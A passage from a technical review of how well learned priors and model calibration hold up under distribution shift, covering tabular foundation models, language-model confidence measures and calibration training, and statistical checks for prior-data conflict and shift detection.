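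Recalibration relabels a forecast's quantiles. If 90% of past outcomes fell below the model's 96% quantile, the user reports that value as the 90% quantile from then on. When this relabelling was fitted on the earliest fifth of the forecasts and tested on the rest, it reduced the error by 37% when pooled, 19% when measured by step, and 15% when measured by step and value.

The gains are smaller because a single relabelling shifts the results for every step in the same direction. Suppose 95% of outcomes fall below the 90% quantile one step ahead, but only 85% do two steps ahead. The pooled figure is exactly right, and any relabelling that lowers the first number also lowers the second, which is already too low. The paper proves that no single relabelling can bring the error by step below half the difference between the first two columns. When the researchers fitted the relabelling on randomly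 chosen forecasts instead of the earliest ones, the pooled error fell by 67%, so changes in the series over time probably explain much of why recalibration is limited in practice.

### Tables: when either prior can be the wrong one

TabPFN is the best-known PFN for tables. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with a GP on engineering test functions, using default settings for both. The GP's prior is much simpler than TabPFN's and is mainly the assumption that similar inputs give similar outputs.

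They scored each 95% interval by its width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it. Both width and distance are measured in standard deviations of the outcome, and lower scores are better. For a normally distributed outcome, the best interval that ignores the inputs would score about 4.7. The table shows the width and the penalty for data with little noise.

| Function and number of examples | GP width | GP penalty | TabPFN width | TabPFN penalty |
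|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank (10 inputs), 100 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 2.27 | 0.19 |
| Griewank (10 inputs), 400 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Buckling (4 inputs), 40 | 0.04 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Buckling (4 inputs), 160 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Rosenbrock (10 inputs), 100 | 1.62 | 0.58 | 2.02 | 0.07 |
| Rosenbrock (10 inputs), 400 | 1.19 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

On the Griewank function with 100 examples, the GP scored 0.11 and TabPFN 2.46. The GP could predict the function almost perfectly because its prior suits smooth functions. TabPFN's prior made it less accurate, with a typical error of 0.51, but its uncertainty was fairly well calibrated. Its intervals extended about 1.1 on either side, which is roughly the right width for errors of that size.

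The Buckling problem, which mixes numbers and categories, gave the opposite result. With 40 examples, the GP's predictions were more accurate than TabPFN's, with a typical error of 0.17 compared with 0.42. But the GP's intervals extended only 0.02 on either side, so it was penalized heavily and scored worse, at 1.57 to TabPFN's 0.66. With ten times as much noise, the GP scored 3.38 and TabPFN 1.04. One likely reason is that the GP estimates the settings of its prior from the same 40 examples and then treats those estimates as exact. The same mistake makes empirical Bayes intervals too narrow when there are few earlier tasks.

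With 160 examples, the GP scored better on Buckling at both noise levels. On Griewank, more data reduced TabPFN's disadvantage but didn't remove it. Extra data helped TabPFN more on Rosenbrock, where it went from a near tie to a score less than a third of the GP's. So neither prior was safer in general. When they failed in these examples, TabPFN tended to be underconfident and the GP overconfident, and overconfidence is worse for most purposes.

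TabPFN also does well on data unlike ordinary tables. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used it to classify images, texts and sounds from the numbers a pretrained encoder produced for each. Across 22,820 trials on 14 datasets, it had the best average rank of nine classifiers on both ECE and log loss. In a representative setting, the other classifiers' average ECE was 2.1 to 5.3 times TabPFN's. TabPFN was also more accurate, but mainly with at least 50 examples per class and at most 32 numbers per item.

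This is encouraging, because TabPFN's developers didn't design its simulated tables to imitate such data. But the average of the other eight classifiers is a weak baseline, since most of them were not recalibrated in the main comparison. The labelled examples and test items in each trial also came from the same dataset, so the trials don't test within-task shift.

### Are the shifted benchmarks really unfamiliar?

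Researchers define shift relative to the fine-tuning data or the clean test set, but pretraining may already have included the kind of data they treat as new.

In the running example, suppose that the fine-tuning tasks have means from N(0, 1) and the shifted benchmark has means from N(0, 4). A learner with the prior N(0, 1) has 78% coverage on the benchmark. A pretrained learner that had already learned N(0, 4) from a broader collection would have 95% coverage and look robust. But on tasks from N(0, 25), which are new to both learners, the pretrained learner's coverage would be about 83%. Its benchmark result would be correct, but wouldn't show how well it handles tasks that its pretraining didn't cover.

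Some overlap between pretraining and test data is easy to find. Zhang and colleagues' image datasets include miniImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, and two of their encoders had been trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP was trained on images from across the web, which must have included many drawings, so going from photographs to drawings is probably not a shift for CLIP, as it would be for a classifier trained from scratch on photographs. The car models and dog breeds left out of prompt tuning were also hardly new to CLIP.

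Hekler and colleagues found signs that overlap with the pretraining data matters. They fine-tuned four of the ImageNet designs on about 10,000 images of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. This time ECE rose with the corruption for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers conclude that the earlier robustness came from training, particularly pretraining on "vast amounts of similar data". This is plausible, but fine-tuning could also have removed the models' initial underconfidence. Without underconfidence to offset the loss of accuracy, ECE would rise under shift whether or not the pretraining data were similar.

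Two results suggest that overlap isn't the whole explanation. In Roschewitz and colleagues' tests, pretrained models were also better calibrated on medical scans, which are much rarer on the web than photographs (although one of the five models used for these tasks had been trained on biomedical images). In the satellite study, the encoders pretrained on the images most like the test images were more overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues point out that developers often blur and recolour photographs during pretraining, while satellite models are mostly trained on cropped, flipped or partly hidden images. If this difference explains the overconfidence, overlap with the type of corruption matters more than overlap with the subject.

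For time series, Michael and colleagues warn that public benchmarks can overstate the performance of models trained on public data. They therefore used Romanian traffic counts and Polish electricity demand from 2024–25, both collected too recently to have been in the training data. On the Polish data, the coverage of TiRex's 80% intervals was within four percentage points of 80%, while Sundial's intervals contained only about 35% of outcomes. The models could not have memorised these data, but recent data don't make the task novel. Polish electricity demand follows daily and seasonal cycles, as it does in most countries, so a model trained on data from other power grids has a good prior for it.

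A cleaner test would leave a whole kind of data out of pretraining and then measure calibration on it. Goddard and colleagues did this for accuracy, training small transformers on only some directions of a regression task. Testing a large image or forecasting model this way would require pretraining it again, which few researchers outside the companies that build such models can afford.

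## Does the calibration of language models carry over to unfamiliar questions?

A language model's task changes with every prompt, and few developers publish the text their models learned from. Unfamiliar questions are therefore even harder to identify than unfamiliar images are for image models. Most researchers instead compare kinds of questions, such as mathematics and trivia, or questions in English and Marathi. They also have to choose how to measure the model's confidence, because a written answer doesn't come with a probability of being right.

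### Three measures of confidence

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. One measure of its confidence is the probability of the tokens in its answer. A second is agreement, the share of its answers that match when it answers the same question repeatedly. A third is stated confidence, the number it gives when asked how sure it is.

These measures can differ widely. A model might write "Paris" 40% of the time and "It's Paris" 60% of the time, so neither wording has a high probability even though the model always answers Paris. Reasoning can instead make the probability of the answer's wording too high. Suppose a model works through a problem ten times and gets 12 in six runs and other answers in four. By the end of each run, its reasoning already contains the answer, so the final token has a probability near 100%. If the model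 also writes that it is 90% sure of 12, its confidence in that answer is nearly 100% by token probability, 60% by how often it gives the answer, and 90% by its stated confidence.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compares the measures on nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. The last column shows how often a measure gives a right answer more confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

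| Measure | ECE, mathematics | ECE, question answering | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole response | 0.102 | 0.293 | 66% |
| Token probability, final answer | 0.147 | 0.445 | 62% |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 64% |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 84% |

Agreement among sampled answers did best by far, but it requires many answers to each question. It also measures consistency rather than correctness, so if a model learned the wrong date for a battle, all 100 samples may give that date.

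### Why pretraining might calibrate meanings

A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of existing text. This training does not explicitly target confidence in an answer's meaning, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) proposes a reason why base models should still be calibrated over meanings. The paper measures confidence by sampling 50 answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the largest group's share of the total.

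Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Moving ten points of probability from its favourite answers to the others would reduce its average log loss by

0.6 × log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.3) = 0.023.

Pretraining minimises log loss, so it should find an improvement this simple. The full argument has three steps.

1. A model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
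2. Pretraining leaves no improvement that the model could easily learn. This is an assumption, with some theoretical support.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide among meanings. They prove only that a small addition to such a model could represent the adjustment, which doesn't guarantee that training would find it.

The third condition arises because the model writes one token at a time. To reduce "Paris" answers from 70% to 60%, it has to multiply the probability of each first word that always leads to Paris by 6/7, and the probability of each one that never does by 4/3. If 70% of the answers that start with "The" mean Paris, the probability of "The" should stay the same. The model therefore has to predict how often each first word will lead to each answer. It can plausibly do this for a question about a capital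 city, but not for a mathematics problem it hasn't worked through yet.

The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or a program can verify, instead of minimising log loss.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets: one of grade-school mathematics, one of mostly competition-level mathematics, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose factual questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4o.

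Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated on all four question sets, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A model that got most SimpleQA questions wrong but was still well calibrated must have given widely scattered answers to them.

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The clearest evidence comes from three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with log loss, and both were better calibrated than a third version, which developers had trained further on comparisons between better and worse answers. This matches the theory's prediction, but the evidence covers only one family of models.

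Step-by-step reasoning also made models poorly calibrated in mathematics, but base models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but enough runs gave wrong answers that its share of the runs was well below 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on these problems and overconfident on competition problems.

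Strictly, the theory applies only when the test questions come from the distribution the model trained on. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining is broad enough for models to behave as if they had trained on the four datasets. They don't expect this for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A model that learned a misconception from human text could well repeat it in every sample.

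Even within the training distribution, a model can be poorly calibrated on rare topics. If one training question in a million concerns some topic, correcting the ten-point error on that topic would lower the average loss by only 0.000000023, so training would do little to correct it. Errors on rare topics also have little effect on average coverage.

A user could test whether a model can predict its own answers on a new task, because the test doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But passing it wouldn't show that the model's answers are right. A Bayesian model whose prior excludes means above 3 can predict its own output perfectly and still be wrong when the true mean is 5.

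### Hard questions and unfamiliar questions

Researchers often test calibration on unfamiliar questions that are also harder, and difficulty alone can make calibration worse. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to state their confidence in their answers to six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where they got 59% right, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Newer models have since replaced these, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

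LifeEval, one of the six sets, isolates the effect of difficulty by varying how close a guess must be. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US life tables. The models' stated probability averaged 34.2% for guesses within one year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for guesses within 20 years, when the true probability was 92.0%.

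These questions require the same knowledge whatever the margin, so the narrow version is as familiar as the wide one. Yet the models went from 11 points underconfident on the wide version to 25 points overconfident on the narrow one, because their confidence fell by 46 points while the true probability fell by 82. A model whose confidence followed a straight line between those two averages would be calibrated on questions it gets right 66% of the time. If an unfamiliar dataset reduced its accuracy to 20%, its stated confidence would be about 40%, and a researcher could easily blame the overconfidence on the unfamiliarity.

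Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern to noise in the models' confidence, which makes that confidence change too little with difficulty. The five reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty better. Their ECE on LifeEval averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models.

Overconfidence harms the user whether the model is overconfident because a question is hard or because it is unfamiliar, but the two causes have different remedies. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare familiar and unfamiliar questions that the model gets right about equally often.

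### Calibration trained on mathematics

Developers can train post-trained models to state their confidence more accurately. A common method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives the model 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3 4B and 8B on 14,000 mathematics problems. The results for the 8B model are below, with accuracy measured after training.

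| Test | Accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 90% | 0.183 | 0.054 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 28% | 0.789 | 0.141 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 26% | 0.735 | 0.599 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 13% | 0.873 | 0.730 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 3% | 0.906 | 0.768 |

AIME and TriviaQA make a good comparison because they were about equally hard for the model, and it started out about equally overconfident on both. Training on mathematics removed most of the calibration error on AIME but less than a fifth of it on TriviaQA, so difficulty can't be the main reason for the poor transfer. The contrast was smaller for the 4B model, which had an expected calibration error of 0.311 on AIME and 0.551 on TriviaQA after training. The AIME results may also be imprecise, because the exam has only 30 problems a year.

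In Zhang and colleagues' results, a 4B model trained on 10,000 factual questions was about as well calibrated on mathematics as one trained on mathematics itself. Its ECE was 0.322 on AIME 2025 and 0.103 on the easier AMC competition, compared with 0.311 and 0.131 after training on mathematics. These figures don't support their conclusion that calibration transfers poorly in this direction too. Perhaps a small model learns more about low confidence from factual questions, because it gets so many of them wrong.

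In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) got much better transfer from mathematics. Their models state confidence twice. The first number, given before reasoning, should match the share of attempts at the problem that succeed. The second, given after the answer, should match the probability that that answer is right. They trained 7B and 30B models on 30,000 mathematics problems and compared them with models rewarded only for correct answers. The table gives the ECE of the final stated confidence.

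| Test | 7B, correctness reward only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, correctness reward only | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

The 30B CALIBER model got 58% of GPQA and 57% of TriviaQA right, but its calibration error was over four times as large on TriviaQA. This again suggests that calibration learned on mathematics carries over better to other reasoning than to recall, although the 7B model doesn't show the pattern. On SimpleQA, both CALIBER models were right only 5% of the time. Their Brier scores were 0.16 and 0.21, worse than the 0.05 they would have got by stating 5% confidence on every question.

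Another method in the comparison trained the 30B model to state its confidence only before reasoning. The model's ECE was 0.023 on mathematics, where its accuracy was 83%, but 0.756 on SimpleQA. The results on all four datasets are consistent with the model stating about 80% confidence for every question, like the classifier that answered "cat" with 70% confidence for every picture.

Choosing a training method by its calibration on mathematics can also lead to worse calibration on unfamiliar questions. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two confidence statements, the 7B model's ECE improved slightly on mathematics, to 0.024, but worsened on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529.

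The two studies disagree mainly because they used different models and trained them on different problems. Finlay and colleagues also tested RLCR, and their models' ECE on TriviaQA was 0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for Qwen3. Their models knew far more of the answers and were less overconfident to begin with. They had also trained on problems that another model solved at most 70% of the time, which probably gave them more wrong answers to learn from.

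### Other ways to transfer calibration

Separate confidence predictors have given mixed results. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a predictor on mathematical reasoning, and it stayed well calibrated on factual questions, though it worked less well on models whose later training had changed their internal representations more. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trained predictors on a model's internal representations, and found no consistent benefit when it transferred them between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

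Simple recalibration can make calibration worse, as it did for some image models. Zollo and colleagues recalibrated token probabilities to match agreement, which reduced the ECE on mathematics to 0.045 when the test questions came from the same dataset. On a different mathematics dataset, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 without recalibration. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, likewise argue that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. They instead fine-tune the model to spread its probability more widely. This suits the overconfident models they study, but could worsen calibration on easy questions where a model is already underconfident.

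Zhang and colleagues propose adapting the model to the new questions without an answer key. Their method, TTCL, samples 32 answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct, and trains the model to state each answer's frequency as its confidence. For the 8B model trained on mathematics, this reduced the ECE from 0.730 to 0.290 on Natural Questions and from 0.599 to 0.426 on TriviaQA. The error is still large, and the method can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

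### Other languages and local knowledge

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much stronger than the models above but no longer the latest. He translated English questions into Marathi, an Indian language, and had native speakers write 201 new questions from local news. The table shows the ECE of the confidence each model stated after answering.

| Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
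|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA in English | 0.194 | 0.077 |
| TriviaQA in Marathi | 0.189 | 0.122 |
| Local questions in Marathi | 0.287 | 0.255 |
| Mathematics in English | 0.315 | 0.108 |
| Logic puzzles in English | 0.286 | 0.472 |

Translation made little difference to GPT-5.4's calibration and a modest difference to Claude's, while both were clearly worse calibrated on the local questions. This fits the idea that missing knowledge matters more than an unfamiliar language. But Kale points out that the local questions differ from the translated ones in other ways, and without matched accuracy, difficulty could explain the gap. GPT-5.4 was also about as badly calibrated on English mathematics and logic as on local news, though the study limited outputs to 450 tokens, which may have cut some of its mathematical and logical reasoning short.

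*Shared Doubt* (2026) provides more evidence that accuracy matters. It trained confidence predictors in one language and used them in another without retraining. Calibration carried over best when the language model was about equally accurate in both languages, probably because the predictor had learned roughly the right base rate of correct answers.

### Predicting the success of a new agent

The same problem arises when one model predicts the success of another. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, audited a model that uses the first steps of a coding agent's run to predict whether the run will succeed. To save resources, the model stops the run once it is at least 95% confident of success or failure. The data cover ten agents on 500 programming tasks. Cao held out one agent at a time and trained the model on the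 other nine.

Overall, predictions of success came true 94.7% of the time, close to their average confidence of 96.6%. For gpt-5-mini, however, only 78% of the 235 predicted successes came true. For claude-opus-4.6, the predictor was overconfident by 11 points when it predicted failure, though it made only 41 such predictions.

Part of the error comes from the change in base rate. Suppose the training agents succeed on 70% of tasks and the new agent on 50%. The odds of success fall from 7:3 to 1:1, so the odds of every prediction should be multiplied by 3/7, which turns 96.6% into 92.4%. This correction reduced the gap for gpt-5-mini from 19 points to 14. But it requires the new agent's true success rate, which the predictor is supposed to save people from measuring.

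Cao then trained each predictor on eight agents and applied it to the remaining two, so that differences in training couldn't explain differences between the pair. The median difference in calibration error was 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures, both below the 5 points Cao had set in advance as evidence of a general problem. But the errors for gpt-5-mini and claude-opus-4.6 persisted whichever agents the predictor was trained on.

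On a second benchmark, TerminalBench, the predictor's confidence never rose high enough to predict a success for gpt-5-mini, and the error for claude-opus-4.6 didn't meet Cao's criteria for persistence. The errors may therefore depend on the combination of agent and benchmark, which would make them hard to predict from tests of the same agent on other benchmarks.

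## Can data from the new task reveal that the learned prior does not apply?

A learned prior predicts what data from a new task should look like, so a learner can compare the actual data with those predictions before relying on inferences that use the prior. George Box proposed a general check of this kind in 1980, and *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) adapted it to test the prior separately from the rest of the model. Such checks work well with plenty of data, but they often fail to detect a prior that does not apply when there are few data, which is when the prior matters most.

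### How surprising are the data?

In the running example, a measurement is a task mean from N(0, 1) plus noise from N(0, 1), so the prior predicts that z will follow N(0, 2). The check computes a p-value, the probability under N(0, 2) of a value at least as improbable as the observed one:

p = 2(1 − Φ(|z|/√2)).

A measurement of z = 2 gives p = 0.16, and z = 4 gives p = 0.005. A check at the 5% level flags the measurement when |z| exceeds 1.96 × √2, or 2.77.

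For a task with a true mean of 3, the alarm sounds 59% of the time. In the other 41% of cases, an analyst who is reassured by the lack of an alarm will trust the 95% interval, but it never contains 3. Its upper end is z/2 + 1.39, and z is at most 2.77 when there is no alarm, so the interval ends at or below 2.77. When the alarm sounds and the analyst distrusts the interval, it contains 3 about 69% of the time.

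The check also raises false alarms. Suppose 990 of 1,000 new tasks fit the prior and ten come from a different population, with means of 3. The check will flag about 50 of the 990 tasks that fit the prior and six of the other ten.

### What more measurements reveal

Under the prior, the average of n measurements follows N(0, 1 + 1/n). The table shows how often the check raises an alarm for three tasks and the coverage of the 95% interval for the most unusual one.

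| Measurements | Alarm, μ = 1.5 | Alarm, μ = 2 | Alarm, μ = 3 | Coverage, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22% | 59% | 41% |
| 5 | 7% | 37% | 97% | 79% |
| 10 | 4% | 43% | 99.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 0% | 62% | 100% | 94% |

More data make the check less likely to flag the task with a true mean of 1.5. Evans and Moshonov show that as n grows, the p-value approaches 2(1 − Φ(|μ|)), which is 0.13 for a mean of 1.5 and 0.003 for a mean of 3. With unlimited data, the check flags a task only if its true mean lies in the outer 5% of the prior, so a task from an unrelated population passes if its mean is typical under the prior.

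At μ = 3, the alarm is certain to go off only after the interval's coverage has nearly recovered. Evans and Moshonov therefore treat whether a conflict exists and whether it affects the conclusions as separate questions. A conflict detected with a hundred measurements may no longer affect the conclusions.

Clinical trials use the same check. In *bayprior*, Penn (2026) describes software that applies it with a default threshold of 0.05, and warns that such checks usually lack the power for a yes-or-no decision. In Penn's made-up cancer trial, the experts' prior for the response rate has a mean of 36%, and 18 of 40 patients respond, which gives p = 0.50. By the same formula, the check would have flagged a response rate as too high for the prior only at 25 or more responses (62.5%), though the trial was meant to distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 30%.

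### Excluded tasks and shifted task distributions

Suppose the prior excludes means above 3 and the true mean is 3.5. The check raises an alarm about 77% of the time with one measurement and nearly always with ten. But a check on the average can miss other tasks that the prior excludes. If the mean is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the check raises an alarm only 3% of the time with ten measurements, although the 95% interval contains the true mean only about 50% of the time. The spread of the ten measurements would reveal the problem. Evans and Moshonov therefore recommend testing the model of the measurements first, and the prior only if that model passes.

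The p-value can also depend on the scale of the data, as *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) notes. Hoff's radon data are on a log scale, where a reading of −2.77 in the running example gives p = 0.05. If the analyst exponentiates the reading and compares probability densities on the raw scale, p is 0.83, because the density there is highest for low readings. In 2010, Michael Evans and Gun Ho Jang proposed a version of the p-value that does not depend on the scale.

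A shift in the task distribution is hard to detect from one task. If new tasks come from N(0, 4) instead of N(0, 1), the alarm rate rises only from 5% to 21%, so a single alarm is weak evidence of a shift. With fifty new tasks the shift is obvious, because z² will average about 5 instead of the 2 expected under the learned prior. *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (Bayarri and Castellanos) compares ways to test a model's distribution across groups (here, tasks) without first specifying an informative prior for it.

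The check in *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) is easy to confuse with these, but it tests whether an algorithm or network computes the posterior correctly near the observed data. It draws parameters from the posterior, simulates further data from each draw, updates on the old and new data together, and tests whether the draws' ranks within the updated posteriors are uniform. This improves on ordinary simulation-based calibration, which can miss errors that affect only a small part of the prior. But both versions test the computation and not the prior, so an exact posterior passes even when the prior is wrong.

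### The likelihood of a few examples: UnLiMiTD and LUMA

For most neural networks, the prior's predictions can't be computed exactly. Almecija, Sharma and Azizan (2022) avoid this problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning for Multimodal Task Distributions* with UnLiMiTD, which approximates the network by a linear function of its weights.

1. Choose reference weights and compute J, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes.
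2. Give the changes in the weights a normal prior with mean m and covariance Σ. The predicted labels for any set of inputs are then also normal, with mean Jm and covariance V = JΣJᵀ + σ²I, where σ² is the noise variance.
3. Score a task's labelled examples Y by their negative log-likelihood, ½[(Y − Jm)ᵀV⁻¹(Y − Jm) + log det V + constant].
4. Adjust the reference weights, m and Σ to lower this score on the earlier tasks. A high score on a new task then suggests that the task is unfamiliar.

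In the running example the score is z²/4 plus a constant, so it ranks measurements exactly as the simple check does.

If the earlier tasks form separate families, a single normal prior describes them poorly. Suppose half have means near −5 and half near 5. A normal prior fitted to all of them is centred at 0, so a new task with mean 0 looks typical, although no earlier task was like it. UnLiMiTD can instead use a mixture with one normal prior per family, which makes a measurement of 0 very improbable.

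Park, Almecija and colleagues developed the method into LUMA in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (2022; latest version at a 2026 conference). They first trained LUMA on sine waves and tested whether it could detect straight lines and parabolas as unfamiliar. They then trained it on both sine waves and lines, so only parabolas were unfamiliar. The table gives the probability that an unfamiliar task gets a higher score than a familiar one after five examples. Guessing would give 0.5.

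| Method | Trained on sine waves | Trained on sine waves and lines |
|---|---|---|
| LUMA | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Transformer neural process | 0.996 | 0.522 |
| PLATIPUS, a Bayesian version of MAML | 0.820 | 0.668 |
| Deep Kernel Transfer, a GP on learned features | 0.253 | 0.195 |

The neural process was almost perfect with one family but little better than guessing with two. Park and colleagues attribute the second result to how it compresses a task's examples into a single summary. Deep Kernel Transfer usually scored the unfamiliar tasks as more familiar than the familiar ones, so uncertainty that grows with distance from the examples cannot replace a check on the task itself.

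LUMA's results are impressive for five examples, but parabolas are easy to tell from sine waves and lines. A sine wave with a slightly unusual amplitude would be a harder test, and closer to the task at μ = 3. The ranking measure also makes a detector look better than it is. In the running example, a task at μ = 3 scores higher than a familiar task 92% of the time, yet the 5% check detects it only 59% of the time. LUMA also applies only to regression so far.

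### When a robot breaks its performance bound

The checks above flag any surprising data, whether or not it affects performance. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) look for worse performance directly. They train a robot's controller with a PAC-Bayes bound on its average cost in the training environments, where each attempt has a cost between 0 and 1. If the robot does much worse than the bound in new environments, they conclude that those environments come from a different, harder distribution.

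With n new environments, the method raises an alarm if

average cost − √(ln(1/δ′)/2n) > upper bound on training cost.

The square-root term allows for chance variation among the new environments. If the bound fails with probability at most δ, the false-alarm rate is at most δ + δ′. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, that rate is at most 5%, and the allowance for ten trials is 0.40. A robot with a guaranteed failure rate of at most 10% would then have to fail in at least six of the ten trials to trigger an alarm. If its true failure rate had risen to 40%, the alarm would be triggered only 17% of the time.

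A reversed version of the test declares the environments familiar if the average cost is far enough below a lower bound on the training cost. This lets Farid and colleagues also guarantee a maximum false-negative rate, which limits how often the method wrongly declares environments familiar. It does not guarantee that the method will detect unfamiliar environments, because the method can return "unknown" instead. With ten trials and the same error rates, the method can never declare the environments familiar if the robot's lower bound is below 0.40, however well the robot performs.

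A robot arm learned to pick up mugs by training on 500 simulated ones, with an upper bound of 0.1 on its failure rate. When bowls replaced the mugs, the detection method raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. The method's guarantee of at most 5% false alarms applies to a batch of fixed size, so checking after every attempt could raise the rate above 5%.

In another test, a drone avoided obstacles using depth images. A fan blowing at up to about 5 metres per second eventually triggered the alarm, although wind doesn't appear in the images. Narrower gaps between obstacles made the real drone's task harder but did not trigger the alarm in ten trials.

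The method's main advantage appeared in simulated environments with four randomly placed obstacles, where the drone's average cost was almost the same as in training. The bound-based methods flagged 0.1% of these test sets, while two standard detectors based on the network's output scores flagged 98.6% and 100%.

The drawback is that the robot has to fail before anyone gets a warning. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead, but those predictions could also fail in a new environment. The method could also test the calibration of prediction intervals directly, by counting a cost of 1 whenever a 95% interval misses the outcome.

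### Forcing a tabular model to contradict itself: CALD

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduced CALD, a method for detecting harmful within-task shift in prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) without labels for the new data. Earlier detectors changed the weights of a classifier trained for one task and measured how readily its predictions changed. CALD adapts this idea to PFNs, whose weights normally stay fixed across tasks.

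1. Set aside some labelled rows from the familiar data as an anchor.
2. Take a batch of familiar rows, without labels, and record the PFN's predictions for them.
3. Briefly retrain the decoder, the network's last layers, with two aims: to predict the anchor's labels correctly, and to move away from the recorded predictions on the batch.
4. Record the loss on the anchor, then restore the original weights. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other familiar batches.
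5. Do the same with the new batch. Raise an alarm if its anchor loss is below the 5% quantile of the familiar losses.

A low loss is the warning sign because the decoder can change its answers on the batch with little effect on the anchor only when the network represents the two very differently. If the batch resembles the anchor, changing the answers on one damages the answers on the other, so the anchor loss stays high.

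If nothing has shifted, the new batch's loss is equally likely to take any rank among the losses, so the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen level and K is the number of familiar batches. With α = 5% and K = 50, the bound is 7%. It is guaranteed only if the settings are fixed in advance. Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rates for their main results using data they knew had shifted, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results. A fixed learning rate gave similar average detection, with false-alarm rates near the bound when there was no shift.

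The theory of detection is weaker. They prove that the anchor loss is lower on average under a sufficiently severe shift, but acknowledge that the theorem's condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. The mechanism behind the theorem still appeared on nine of the ten. The two datasets where it was weakest or absent were the same two where the anchor loss barely distinguished familiar from shifted batches.

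They tested CALD on 14 datasets, half of them ordinary tables and half images or text that pretrained encoders had turned into numbers. They counted a shift as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which split the datasets evenly. The table shows average results in each group for CALD and three of the 15 other detectors.

| Detector | Harmful shifts flagged | Harmless shifts flagged |
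|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth, based on gradients | 76% | 36% |
| MMD, based on differences between batches | 94% | 83% |

By these averages, CALD with TabICL is the best of the five overall, but only modestly better than using the model's highest class probability. With TabPFN, CALD does worse than GradOrth on harmless shifts and about the same on harmful ones. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, CALD detected the shift every time with TabICL but only 19% of the time with TabPFN. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's decoder, about a tenth the size of TabICL's, is too small to separate the batches.

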